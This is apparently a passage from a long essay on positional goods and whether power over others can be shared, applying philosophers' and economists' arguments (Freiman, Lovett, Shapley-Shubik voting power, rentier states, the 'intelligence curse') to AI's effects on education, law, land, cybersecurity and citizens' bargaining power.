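| **Robinson takes the dangerous job** | Robinson 105, Friday 85 | 90 each |

Robinson does better in the dangerous job whatever Friday does, and Friday does better in it whatever Robinson does. Both therefore take it and end up with 90, and neither is paid more than the other. A law requiring both jobs to be safe would give each of them 100. Two AI companies could have the same problem if each would prefer to test its models thoroughly but cares a great deal about releasing them before the other does.

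### A test for positional goods

Most philosophers now use the definition given by the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, that a good is positional when its value to a person depends on her relative position in its distribution. Brighouse and Swift concluded that taking some of a positional good from those with the most makes everyone else's share more valuable. For example, if nobody had a doctorate, a master's degree would count for more with employers. This gives people who care about the poor a reason to take a positional good from the rich even if nobody else receives it, though many of them see no point in taking things from the rich in that way.

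Brighouse and Swift wrote that with positional goods "the only way to give more to some is to give less to others". Freiman turned this into a test, under which a good is positional only if increasing its supply can't help those who have less of it unless their relative position changes. Starting gates in a race are positional by this test, because moving every runner's gate forward by ten metres doesn't improve the last runner's chances. There can be any number of gates, but they are useful only for winning a medal that only one runner can have. Political power is another common example.

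Freiman also distinguishes goods that are positional *in principle* from goods that are positional *in practice*. If a good is positional in principle, more of it could not help those lower down. If it is positional only in practice, more of it could help them, but too little or too late to matter. Apples are not positional in either sense. A rich shopper can outbid a poor one for the last apple on any given day, but farmers can grow more.

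In his main example, Mary, who has a master's degree, loses a job to Donna, who has a doctorate. Donna then cures cancer and uses her new funding to hire Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost. Mary is still less educated than Donna, but her degree has become more useful to her. So education as a way to get work is not positional in principle.

Freiman argues that education is not positional in practice either, citing an estimate that each year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to a country's growth rate. If a government cut average schooling by a year and growth fell from 3% to 2.42%, a worker who started on $20,000 would lose nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career. This is a good reason not to ban doctorates, although the calculation assumes that one year less of schooling slows growth for half a century and that wages grow as fast as the economy. If machines can replace most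 workers, wages may grow more slowly than the economy.

Freiman makes a similar argument about wealth and self-respect. Philosophers compare themselves with other philosophers and pay little attention to how they rank at golf. A richer society can afford more clubs, hobbies and professions, each with its own ranking, so more people can do well in one they care about. The economist Vlad Tarko reaches a similar conclusion from a model of status contests. He writes, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests*, that markets tend to break up the worst contests into competing hierarchies, while governments often support a single one.

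Having many rankings helps less if one of them affects all the others. Cass (2023) replies in *Positional Goods and Social Equality* that someone can win an event at the Paralympics and still face stigma everywhere else. People may also need a certain amount of money before others take them seriously. In Adam Smith's time a labourer was ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, and today a person without a smartphone or an address has trouble doing ordinary things.

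Cass accepts that growth can help with education and wealth, whose value depends on how much others have. Societies can also weaken the link between position and reward. In Sweden, for example, people have risen to high political office through the trade unions rather than elite universities. Neither method works for a good that is itself a position, such as first place in a race. Cass counts equal citizenship among these goods. Everyone can have it at once, but only if nobody ranks above anyone else.

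### The same AI in different uses

Freiman's test can be applied to AI by imagining that everyone's AI improves and nobody's rank changes, and asking whether the people with the worst AI are better off. The answer depends on what they use it for, so the same model can be an ordinary good in the morning and a positional one in the afternoon:

| What the AI can do | Use in which everyone can gain | Use in which people compete |
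|---|---|---|
| Explain medical research | Choosing a treatment for a rash | Getting one of 40 places in a drug trial |
| Write well | Writing to a grandmother abroad | Applying for a job that 200 people want |
| Forecast the weather | Deciding when to harvest | Buying wheat before other traders learn of a drought |
| Find flaws in software | Repairing one's own programs | Breaking into a rival's |

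Most medical advice belongs in the middle column. A mother who learns from a chatbot how to treat her child's diarrhoea loses nothing if a million other mothers learn the same thing. If the illness is infectious, she gains, because her child is less likely to catch it again. In *Note Biografiche*, Fred Hirsch's son Donald gives knowledge about hygiene and AIDS as an example of something worth spreading widely, since copying information costs almost nothing. But he notes that where knowledge is power, it can be "the ultimate positional good".

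Brighouse and Swift would add that good health helps people compete for jobs, since a healthy applicant can work longer than a sick one. But if AI makes both applicants healthier, both still feel better, whoever gets the job. Medical AI becomes strongly positional only when the treatment is scarce. If every patient uses AI to write a persuasive appeal for the same donated kidney, still only one of them can receive it.

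### Education and job applications

Suppose 1,000 students apply for 100 places at a university, and AI tutors raise everyone's exam mark by ten points. The same 100 students get in, though the other 900 have learned more mathematics, which they may enjoy or use at work. Donald Hirsch recalls that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put its course materials online for anyone to use, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. AI tutors could provide much more of the teaching than those materials did, but they can't create more places at MIT.

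The case of Mary and Donna is also less reassuring with AI than it was in 2014. Donna helps Mary by hiring her. If AI could do Mary's job more cheaply, Donna might cure cancer and spend her new funding on computers instead of on hiring Mary. Mary would benefit from the cure, but her degree would not help her get work. Education would still not be positional in principle, because growth could create jobs for her, but it could become positional in practice if many people competed for a number of jobs that hardly grew.

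AI can also destroy a signal's value by making it available to everyone. Employers used to learn something about an applicant from a well-written covering letter, but they learn very little when every applicant can produce one in seconds. Freiman expected that if governments made educational credentials equal, employers would look for some other way to tell applicants apart, and the same reasoning applies to covering letters. A talented applicant from a poor family may do well if employers turn to supervised tests, but if they turn to personal recommendations, she may be worse off than when her letters stood out.

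### Lawyers on both sides

Legal representation often appears on lists of positional goods, including Cass's. Suppose a tenant and her landlord go to court, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total quality of legal help. The tenant's help has a quality of 1 and the landlord's has a quality of 3:

tenant's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%

If AI makes both sides' help twice as good, the tenant's chance is 2 ÷ 8, still 25%. But if AI adds 4 to each side, her chance rises to 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%. The landlord still has better help, so the order hasn't changed, but the tenant is much better off. Whether legal help passes Freiman's test therefore depends on whether "relative position" means the order of the two sides or the ratio between them.

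When a tenant and a landlord go to court, their chances of winning add up to 100%, so anything that raises the tenant's chances lowers the landlord's. An AI system that gives everyone competent basic legal help does the most for people who had none, so it can help the tenant even if the landlord keeps a lawyer. Once both sides have made every good argument, further improvements in that help may matter very little.

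Some of the benefits are shared. Better arguments on both sides should help judges reach the right decision, which benefits whichever side deserves to win. A clear lease can prevent a dispute. But if both sides use AI to file ten times as many documents, the judge still has the same number of hours to read them. The courts then become congested, like Hirsch's suburb, and every other litigant has to wait longer.

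### Trading speed and scarce land

Speed is close to purely positional when traders race to act on the same news. Imagine two firms competing for $100 million a year in profits. The faster firm gets all of it, or they split it equally if they are equally fast. If each spends $30 million a year on faster AI, they remain equally fast, and each makes $20 million instead of $50 million. As with the towers, each would have lost even more by letting the other get ahead.

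Faster trading has some value for other people because prices reflect news sooner, but someone saving for retirement will hardly notice whether a price adjusts in a thousandth or a millionth of a second. The same firm could use its AI to work out which company has designed a better battery. Investing on that basis could help build the batteries, which might benefit even people who own no shares.

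Land is different, because people could divide it equally if they chose to. When they buy it in a market, how much they get depends on how rich the other buyers are. Suppose two families have the same income, spend the same fraction of it on land, and so get 50 acres each of a 100-acre valley. AI then doubles one family's income and multiplies the other's by ten. If they still spend the same fraction, the first family gets:

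2 ÷ (2 + 10) × 100 ≈ 17 acres

That family can now buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, but it has lost two thirds of its land. Growth that makes everyone richer can therefore leave some people with less of a particular thing, and the effect is larger if AI makes incomes more unequal.

AI could also make land effectively less scarce. Tyssedal notes that a fixed supply matters only when there are no good substitutes. If self-driving cars let people sleep on the way to work, a house 50 miles from the city may be nearly as good as one ten miles away. That would help people who want space and an easy commute, but not those who want the most exclusive address.

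### Cyber attack and defence

Pagano uses national security to show that a good can be both public and positional. Everyone in a country shares the protection of its army, but the army can make people in a rival country less safe. In cybersecurity, fixing a widely used program protects all its users, including foreign ones, but the ability to break into other people's computers gives the attacker power over those people.

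Even defence can be partly positional. Suppose thieves attack whichever hospital has the weakest security. If one hospital buys a better AI security system, the thieves may move on to the next. If every hospital improves equally, the same hospital is still the weakest, but its defences may now be good enough that the thieves give up. Defence is therefore not purely positional, because better security can protect the weakest hospital without changing its rank.

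Giving attackers and defenders the same better AI can change the balance between them. Attackers are likely to gain at first, which was the safety argument for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. In the long run defenders may gain more, if AI helps them remove software flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Two countries with the same AI could therefore both become less safe or both become safer.

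A lead of a few months in AI could be enough for a government to find and use security flaws that a hostile government can't yet detect. A government may want to be able to shut down its rival's power grid and be sure that the rival can't do the same, but the two countries can't both have this advantage.

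## The argument that power over others cannot be shared without loss

People who worry about concentrated power think that all power over others is like a lead in cyber attack, which two rival governments can't both have. Their argument has four steps:

1. Power over others is a relation between someone who holds it and someone who is subject to it.
2. When one person gains such power, somebody else therefore loses.
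3. Growth can't spread it to everyone, as growth can spread medicine.
4. If people with little of it are to have more, people with a lot must give some up.

If the four steps are right, the trickle-down account fails for power over others even if it succeeds for everything else.

The idea is old. Read quotes Hobbes's remark that, between people in conflict, power is only "the excess of the power of one above that of another", so equal powers cancel out. Read also cites the scholar Benedict Anderson, who found that the Javanese traditionally believed the amount of power in the universe was constant. Anderson doubted that Europeans thought differently before the Industrial Revolution. The idea's age is weak evidence for it, because people who had never seen sustained growth had little reason to expect anything valuable to grow.

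### Lewis on power over nature

The writer C. S. Lewis applied this kind of reasoning to technology in his 1943 book *The Abolition of Man*. He objected to the phrase "Man's conquest of Nature" because it suggests that humanity as a whole gains the power, though he didn't deny that science had done people a great deal of good.

Lewis's examples of power over nature were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. In peacetime anyone with the money can fly, but the people who make, own, sell and license aeroplanes can prevent them from doing so. In wartime the same person may be bombed from one. Lewis concluded that power over nature is power "exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". He thought public ownership would change who held this power without removing it. Governments would have power over citizens, majorities over minorities and, unless there was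 a world state, some nations over others.

AI fits this description fairly well. When the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, even customers who had become skilled at using them lost access.

But a supplier's power depends on how easily it can withhold what people need. An airline can charge more or less what it likes if it is the only one flying to an island, but not if it competes with nine others. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer does. Since vaccination wiped out smallpox, nobody has needed a supplier's permission to be safe from it. Lewis shows that new abilities tend to give some people new power over others, but not that this power cancels out the benefit. He himself wrote that each advance leaves humanity "weaker as well as stronger".

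He was more worried about power over people not yet born. If one generation learned to shape its descendants exactly as it pleased, all later generations would be weaker, even with wonderful machines, because that generation would already have decided how they would use them. He expected a few hundred people within that generation to rule billions. He admitted that educators had so far achieved very little of what they planned, and he credited the obstinacy of mothers, nurses and children. A company whose AI taught most of the world's children might meet less resistance.

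### A voting example

Votes are the clearest case of something that people can only divide. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) proposed a way to measure how much power a voting rule gives each member. If members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, one member's vote will be the one that gives it enough votes to pass. A member's power is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which her vote is the deciding one.

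Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara own an AI company and have 50, 30 and 20 votes. A proposal needs 51 to pass.

| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Who makes it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cara | 50, 80, 100 | Ben |
| Ana, Cara, Ben | 50, 70, 100 | Cara |
| Ben, Ana, Cara | 30, 80, 100 | Ana |
| Ben, Cara, Ana | 30, 50, 100 | Ana |
| Cara, Ana, Ben | 20, 70, 100 | Ana |
| Cara, Ben, Ana | 20, 50, 100 | Ana |

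Ana's power is 4/6, and Ben and Cara have 1/6 each. Ben's ten extra votes give him no more power than Cara, because each of them can win only with Ana's support.

If all three get twice as many votes and the number needed to pass a proposal doubles to 102, the same person as before casts the deciding votes in each order, so nobody's power changes. If the three instead have equal power, each has 2/6, which doubles Ben's and Cara's shares from 1/6 and halves Ana's from 4/6.

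Ana could lose that half by giving Ben a single vote. The three would then have 49, 31 and 20 votes, so any two of them could pass a proposal and all three would be equally powerful. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives a similar example in which members with 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes have the same power under majority rule. A small margin can also give one member all the power. The special share at Anthropic carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, so wherever a simple majority of that vote decides, the founders' company has an index of 1 and every other shareholder has 0.

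Exactly one person makes the proposal pass in each order, so Shapley and Shubik's index always adds up to 1, and the example doesn't prove that the total amount of power is fixed. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech 2002) explains that the sociologist James Coleman rejected the index because he thought it suited rivals bargaining over a prize, such as party delegates sharing out government jobs. But most votes decide what a group will do, and everyone in the group has to live with the result. *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover 2000) likewise separates a voter's expected share of a prize from her influence over a decision. Ana, Ben and Cara compete for a prize if they vote on how to divide a dividend, since each dollar for Ana is one that Ben can't have, but not if they vote on whether to release a dangerous model.

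Coleman also measured how easily a group can act at all, by counting the combinations of yes and no votes that lead to action. Three voters can vote in eight ways. With 50, 30 and 20 votes, three of the eight pass the proposal. Influence has a measure of its own, the Penrose-Banzhaf index, which is the chance that a voter's choice decides the result if everyone else is equally likely to vote yes or no:

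| | 50, 30 and 20 votes | Equal votes, two of three needed | Equal votes, all three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana decides the result | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that Ben decides the result | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that Cara decides the result | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a proposal passes | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

In the last two columns the owners are equal, and Shapley and Shubik's index is 1/3 for each of them in both. But if the owners replace unanimity with majority rule, each owner's chance of being decisive doubles, though each also gives up a veto. So on this measure everyone's influence can grow at once, contrary to the second step of the argument. Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding up the three chances, because two people can both be decisive in the same vote.

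Spreading votes more widely can make it harder for a group to act. Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) found that the United Nations Security Council was almost unable to act from the start and that enlarging it made this worse. The original council had 11 members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If nobody abstains, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of yes and no votes lead to action, or 2.8%. With 15 members and nine votes needed, 848 of 32,768 do, or 2.6%.

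Ana still loses when Ben and Cara catch up with her, whichever index she uses. So the fourth step holds for her, even though the total is not fixed.

### A fixed sum and a zero sum

People call power "zero-sum" in two situations, and equality would mean something quite different in each. One is a joint decision, such as whether a town should build a flood wall. Somebody has to decide, and the total say in the decision is fixed, like the number of votes in the town. Equality here means that everyone has the same share of the decision.

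Domination is zero-sum. In Pagano's formula, a lord's +1 and a villager's −1 add up to 0, but the total is also 0 if nobody rules anybody and everyone has 0. When a country frees its serfs, their lords lose the power to command them, but nobody else has to gain that power, and there is no net loss to society.

The total amount of domination can rise or fall, even though each person's gain in power over another is matched by the other's loss. In a village of 100 people, a lord who rules everyone else has power over 99 people. If the village instead consists of 50 couples in which the law makes each wife obey her husband, 50 people are subject to someone else, and if the village repeals that law, nobody is. AI could raise the total by letting one person supervise far more people than before.

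The fourth step therefore needs an amendment. People under someone else's power don't need equal power over others, because they would be free if the power over them disappeared. This matters to anyone who wants to change an oppressive system. According to Read, the political theorist Steven Lukes at first defined power as affecting people against their interests. On that definition, a successful revolt could only replace one set of dominators with another, since rebels need power too. In 2005 Lukes adopted a neutral definition of power and reserved "domination" for the harmful kind.

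### Political liberty

Political power is harder to equalise than a lord's power over serfs, because somebody has to make political decisions. The American philosopher John Rawls worried that equal rights to vote and stand for office mean little if rich people usually control political life. He wanted these liberties to have their "fair value", meaning that everyone should have a roughly equal chance to influence politics, whatever their income.

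*Equal Political Liberties* (Freiman, 2012) explains that Rawls and others gave political liberty this special treatment because it is a positional good. If a city adds seats to its council, each existing member has less influence. A richer citizen can help a poorer one by creating jobs, but she can't make his vote count for more by having two votes herself. So even people who accept unequal incomes as long as the poor are doing well have a reason to object to unequal political power.

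González-Ricoy and Queralt (2018), in *Political Liberties and Social Equality*, contrast the vote with the right to bodily integrity. If a government stops protecting some people from assault, everyone else is as safe as before, but if it takes the vote away from some people, the remaining voters gain power.

In one thought experiment, everyone in a society of 100 people can vote except John. A new law then takes the vote away from 69 others, leaving 30 voters. John has no more power than before, but his standing has improved a little, because only 30 people can now impose their will on him instead of 99. The society has become much less equal. Levelling down further by taking the vote from the last 30 would still not give everyone equal power, because a king, a committee or some other ruler would then have to make the decisions. Having an AI system govern instead would not solve this problem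 either, because either somebody would have to choose its goals or the AI itself would be the ruler.

A society can reduce how much those in power get to decide. González-Ricoy and Queralt note that when a constitution limits political power, lacking a vote does less damage to a person's standing. In a country where no government may ban a religion, for example, believers can be safe without winning an election.

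González-Ricoy and Queralt argue that voters have enormous power together, even if a single vote among millions is worth almost nothing. Similarly, one scientist may add little to a country's technology but belongs to a group that transforms it. This collective power grows when a state becomes more capable, but people without a vote have no share in it. If a government took the vote away from a random 1% of citizens, women as a group would have as much power as before, but a woman who had lost her vote would no longer take part in using it.

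### Power that people accept or hold over each other

A patient who agrees to surgery gives the surgeon great power over her body, and she may be much better off for it. The word "loses" in the second step can therefore mislead, because a person can become more subject to someone else's power without her life going worse.

Lovett (2025), in *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, explains such cases by saying that adults can waive their claim against being under another person's power, just as a boxer who enters the ring waives his claim not to be punched. The waiver counts only if the person gives it freely, has decent alternatives and can take it back, which is why nobody can validly sell himself into slavery. A woman who lets an AI assistant manage her savings can usually dismiss it, but a city that gave one company's AI control of its water, hospitals and police might be unable to withdraw its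 consent.

Two parties can also gain power over each other at the same time. Suppose two countries each make their own AI chips and refine their own minerals. Then one takes over all the chipmaking and the other all the refining. Each can now halt the other's factories, which neither could do before, so both have gained power over the other. Hobbes would subtract one country's power from the other's and find that nothing had changed. The two countries can't both gain an advantage over each other.

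Democracies rely on power of this kind. Read points out that a party which loses an election will accept defeat only if the rules protect its chance of winning later. Each party can remove the other from office, and both benefit from keeping that arrangement. Lovett adds that elections reduce representatives' power over citizens, because a representative who misuses it can lose her seat. Similarly, a strong neighbour who could push you around has much less power over you if the police would arrest him for it, even though none of his strength has passed to you.

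### Freedom from domination

People who have equal power over each other can still be unsafe. If two neighbours could each burn down the other's house and get away with it, both would have reason to be afraid. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would say that each dominates the other. On his account, a person is free when nobody has arbitrary power over her, meaning power to interfere in her life without having to take account of her interests. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one whenever he liked.

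Everyone can have this kind of freedom at once. If a law stops employers from reading their workers' private messages, protecting one worker doesn't weaken the protection of the others. The same is true of bodily integrity, but not of votes, which each count for less as more people get one. Employers lose a power, but the law also protects them if they ever work for someone else. Economic growth can help too, by paying for courts and lawyers and letting more people afford to leave a bad employer.

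But somebody must enforce the law, and a government strong enough to stop every employer from spying is also strong enough to spy on everyone. Pettit answers that the state's power is not arbitrary if citizens control it. But citizens must then have a fair share in political decisions, and one person's share can grow only if other people's shares shrink. So freedom from domination can spread to everyone only if control of whatever protects it is also shared. The third step of the argument is therefore wrong about protection from domination, though it is right about control of whatever provides that protection.

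### Whether unequal wealth is unequal power

The usual objection to unequal wealth is that it leads to unequal power, for example when rich donors buy influence over politicians. Lovett thinks governments could largely solve this problem by banning private donations and restricting lobbying, and says money buys much less political influence in Sweden than in the United States. His own objection is that unequal wealth already is unequal power, because rich people can pay others to do what they want. A government could stop this only by taking away most of what makes them rich.

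This makes his position unusually demanding. If unequal wealth is unequal power, ending poverty by giving everyone plenty is not enough. Only complete equality of wealth removes the problem, and even a teacher with some savings has objectionable power over a neighbour with none. It doesn't matter how the gap arose, just as people who were too lazy to stop a dictator from taking over are still under his power.

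Lovett argues that an offer of money can give one person power over another, even though the recipient, unlike someone who is threatened, seems free to say no. In Lovett's example, a patient will die of a rare disease unless he gets a cure that a doctor has invented, and the doctor will give it to him only if he becomes the doctor's servant. The doctor has the patient completely in his power, even though withholding the cure would leave the patient no worse off than if the doctor had never existed.

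The case is convincing largely because the patient can't afford to refuse. Lovett also mentions an offer from Elon Musk to be his bodyguard for a day, which someone with a good job can decline. This suggests a weaker conclusion, that wealth gives power over people who badly need money. A secure income for everyone might remove most of that power without making wealth equal.

Lovett could answer that rich people can affect others without their agreement. A billionaire who wants a tenant to leave can buy the building. Doing so may take only a small share of his wealth, and Lovett holds that a person has more power when using it costs him less. Lovett puts Jeff Bezos's fortune at $150 billion. If Bezos spent $1 million on getting his way, he would use the same fraction of his wealth as someone with $150,000 who spent $1. Laws that protect tenants would help in the first example, but a government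 would need a great many such laws to cover everything that money can buy.

Another objection is that unequal power is acceptable when it serves everyone. *Power and Equality* (Viehoff 2019) compares doctors on duty, who may park where others can't and make other drivers move aside, with lords who have the same privileges for their carriages. The doctors are not anyone's social superiors if society grants the privileges because everyone's health matters equally, but the lords are if society grants them because it thinks lords matter more. Viehoff thinks friends need equal power, but doubts that all citizens must relate to each other as friends do.

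Lovett's counterexample is a benevolent dictator who governs better than the voters would and may also protect their rights better. Even if everyone knows this and benefits from it, Lovett thinks they are still the dictator's subordinates. Viehoff can agree that they have less power but deny that this makes them inferior. Pettit would point out that the dictator could change his mind.

These views differ over an AI that governed well, never died and reliably kept its goals. There would be little reason to fear that it would change its mind, but Lovett would presumably object just as strongly. Anyone who would no longer object cares about the risks of unequal power, while someone who still would cares about the inequality itself. Whether good government and great wealth could make up for being a subordinate is a separate question.

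Lovett's view also implies that there is some reason to destroy a billionaire's fortune even if nobody else gets any of it. He accepts this, because others would then be less subject to the billionaire's power. Making a healthy person ill to match a sick one, by contrast, helps nobody. The harm from destroying the fortune could still outweigh the benefit, for example if it meant closing a factory that makes vaccines.

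### Whether equal wealth would make power equal

Lovett wants confiscatory taxes on wealth, and Rawls also favoured limiting economic inequality to protect political equality. Freiman argues that such policies could make political power less equal. To capture political power, people need a motive as well as the means. Rich people could buy most of the world's combs, for example, but they don't want to. If a government stops ambitious people from getting rich through business, they have more reason to pursue power in politics. The political theorist Michael Walzer similarly feared that state power would become the main prize.

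Suppose an investor can either build a factory that earns $200,000 a year or lobby for a privilege worth $100,000 a year. She builds the factory. If the government then takes 90% of business profits but doesn't tax what she gains by lobbying, the factory leaves her with $20,000, and lobbying becomes much more attractive. If the government takes 90% of both, she gets only $10,000 from lobbying and still prefers the factory. Some political gains, such as high office or an exemption from the tax, would go untaxed. But the tax would also leave her with less money to lobby with. Freiman accepts that evidence about actual governments, rather than philosophy, has to show which effect is larger.

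Lovett's definition of wealth makes equality even harder to achieve. He measures people's wealth by the resources they actually control, whether or not they own them. An official who decides what happens to confiscated fortunes would then be very rich, even on an ordinary salary, and so would whoever controlled an AI system that made those decisions for her. A tax can't remove that inequality, so other people would need some way to overrule or dismiss the person in charge.

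## Whether people keep their bargaining power when their work is not needed

People have sometimes removed a ruler by refusing to work for him. In March 1920 rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor of Germany. Workers all over the country went on strike, and Berlin lost its trams, gas and electricity. Senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and he gave up after four days.

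The strikers and officials had *leverage*, the bargaining power people have because employers, rulers or armies need their cooperation. The payroll clerk lost hers when software took over the payroll, and her boss no longer has to listen to her. People who worry about concentrated power expect AI to take leverage from nearly everyone. In their view, wealth and capability become power over others because someone who owns enough capable machines can get things done without other people's help, so those people gain nothing by refusing it.

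Workers' bargaining power is different from their pay. The staff of a city's power stations earn a tiny part of its income but could black it out, while a year-long strike by highly paid violinists would stop only concerts. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In this model, people may keep some tasks, but only ones that growth doesn't depend on. A violinist in that economy might live well but couldn't put pressure on a government by striking.

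Some workers have leverage because of what they know. For example, a foreman who is the only person who can keep an old machine running is hard to overrule. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that once AI can record this kind of know-how, which used to be inseparable from the worker, it may become more efficient to put someone else in control.

The sociologist Michael Mann divides power into four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. When Wolfgang Kapp tried to seize power in Germany in 1920, he had soldiers, but strikers could stop the economy, officials ran the state, and many Germans believed that only the elected government had a right to rule. A ruler with AI might need less help from any of these people.

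### Why rulers shared power

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a rich elite lets poor people vote to prevent a revolution. Poor people can sometimes threaten one, for example after a lost war or during a slump. The elite could offer them money, but it would have no reason to keep paying once the threat had passed. The vote is a more believable promise because people can still use it after that. The elite will therefore grant it if it would lose more by repressing the poor than by letting them vote.

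Suppose elected governments would tax away $30 billion of an elite's income each year. Putting down a revolt would cost the elite $50 billion, because strikes would halt production and some soldiers might change sides, so the elite does better by allowing elections. If machines did both the work and the policing, repression might cost only $10 billion, and the elite would be $20 billion better off refusing to hold them.

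*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive because they relied on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a similar argument about industry, which brought workers together in cities and made it worth teaching them to read. Both changes made strikes easier to organise.

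India is a partial exception, since it gave every adult the vote in 1950, when most Indians were farmers. But Indians had leverage over British rule because it needed their cooperation, which Gandhi's campaigns urged them to withhold. India is therefore evidence that democracy doesn't require industrial workers, but not that leverage is unimportant.

Being needed also does not guarantee bargaining power. Slave owners needed their slaves, and the Gulf states could not function without foreign workers, who have almost no say in how those states are run. An employer can send a foreign worker home and hire another. People have bargaining power when they are hard to replace and can act together, and many people lacked it long before AI.

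### Cheap and expensive weapons

George Orwell made a related argument about weapons in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. Ordinary people have a chance against their rulers when the best weapons are cheap and simple, like muskets and rifles. Tanks and bombers are expensive and hard to make, so they favour the few states that can afford them. He feared that the atomic bomb would leave a handful of states that nobody could overthrow.

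The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays from 2025 by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives a much older example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield in chariots. Later, smiths learned to work iron, which was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers. Power spread to more people, and economic inequality fell.

AI has some features of both cheap weapons, such as rifles, and expensive ones. Anyone can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing. But running millions of copies, or building a fleet of military robots for them to control, takes data centres and factories, which few people can afford.

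Trammell and Patel think that ordinary people might keep some bargaining power even if nobody needs their work. People can have such power because their work is needed for production or because they can disrupt it. AI may spread the ability to disrupt production more widely, since one of the main fears about AI is that it will enable more and more people to do great harm. Trammell and Patel hope that society could deliberately preserve a much milder form of this power, enough for people to demand a say in laws and in who gets what. They compare this to people going to the gym to keep fit after the physical work that used to keep them fit disappeared.

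Kulveit and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt this. Governments have always had to consider the risk of protest and revolution, but a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on them. Such a government would have an especially strong motive to disarm people who could do serious damage.

Threatening damage is also a poor substitute for striking. A general strike works only if many people join it, so it roughly measures what the public wants, and the strikers can end it by going back to work. One angry person with a dangerous weapon doesn't represent the public and may do irreversible harm. A society would have to find a form of disruption that needs many people, does little lasting harm and still works against a government with AI. Trammell and Patel say this will take imagination, and they don't describe such a system in detail.

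### The comparison with oil states

A *rentier state* is a government that gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues write that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, it might treat its citizens the same way.

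*Position* (2026) makes this comparison and proposes taxing AI companies on each token their models process. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. But a government that depended on a token tax would also depend on AI revenue, so the tax could pay for people's needs without restoring any of their bargaining power.

Qatar shows that a government can look after its citizens without sharing power with them. It charges them no income tax and provides free schools and health care, but it bans political parties. Norway also has a great deal of oil, and it is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had been a democracy for generations when it struck oil in 1969, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they are there first. That is encouraging for existing democracies, though a fully automated country would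 not need its people's work and taxes as Norway still does.

Political scientists disagree about how much oil contributes to autocracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared countries and found that those with more oil were less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more autocratic. Some oil states may have been autocratic before they had oil. The oil comparison therefore makes it more plausible that people lose bargaining power when their work is not needed, but can't settle the question.

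### Capital after AGI and the intelligence curse

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine notes that it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. Samuel Langley had far more money to build an aeroplane than the Wright brothers, but they beat him to it. Rich people struggle to tell who is talented, and the most talented people often care more about their own projects than about money. An AGI that does research has no projects of its own, and anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of it.

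Rich people could then turn money directly into results, and talented outsiders would lose one of their main routes to influence. For example, an investment fund that now has to find and persuade good founders could run hundreds of start-ups staffed entirely by AI. Laine expects politics to change less, because most people will probably still want human politicians.

Laine applies the same reasoning to governments. States began to treat people better partly because moral ideas changed and they could afford to, but also because a strong state needed educated workers, inventive scientists and prosperous customers. AI would make states richer while removing these selfish reasons. Adam Smith wrote that we owe our dinner to the baker's self-interest rather than his benevolence. Laine thinks that people with no work to offer would have to depend on benevolence.

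In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine add competition between states. Even a government that wants to be generous could fall behind one that spends the same money on more AI. Suppose two fully automated countries start out equally rich, and investments there earn 50% a year. The first country reinvests 30% of its income and the second reinvests 50%, so their economies grow by 15% and 25% a year. After ten years, the second economy is about 2.3 times as large:

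(1.25 ÷ 1.15)^10 ≈ 2.3

The generous country is still four times as rich as when it started. It has to cut its spending on people only if its rival's size threatens it, and many small countries today are safe beside much larger ones because they have allies or because conquering them would not be worth it. That could change if AI makes conquest easier. Drago and Laine acknowledge that outcomes do not depend only on incentives, and that culture and institutions can counteract them for a long time.

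### Why rich countries support people who don't work

Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country makes large payments, such as pensions, to people whose labour it doesn't value highly, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. They see no law of nature that would prevent this from continuing. Rich people who cheat on their taxes today face courts and inspectors funded by other rich people's taxes, and those others pay because they would face the same treatment if they didn't. Such an arrangement could in principle support everyone else indefinitely.

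This is good evidence against the simplest version of the leverage argument, that people get only what their work is worth to those in power. It is weaker evidence about a world in which nobody's work is needed, because pensioners vote in large numbers, have children who work, and are supported by workers who nearly all hope to become pensioners themselves.

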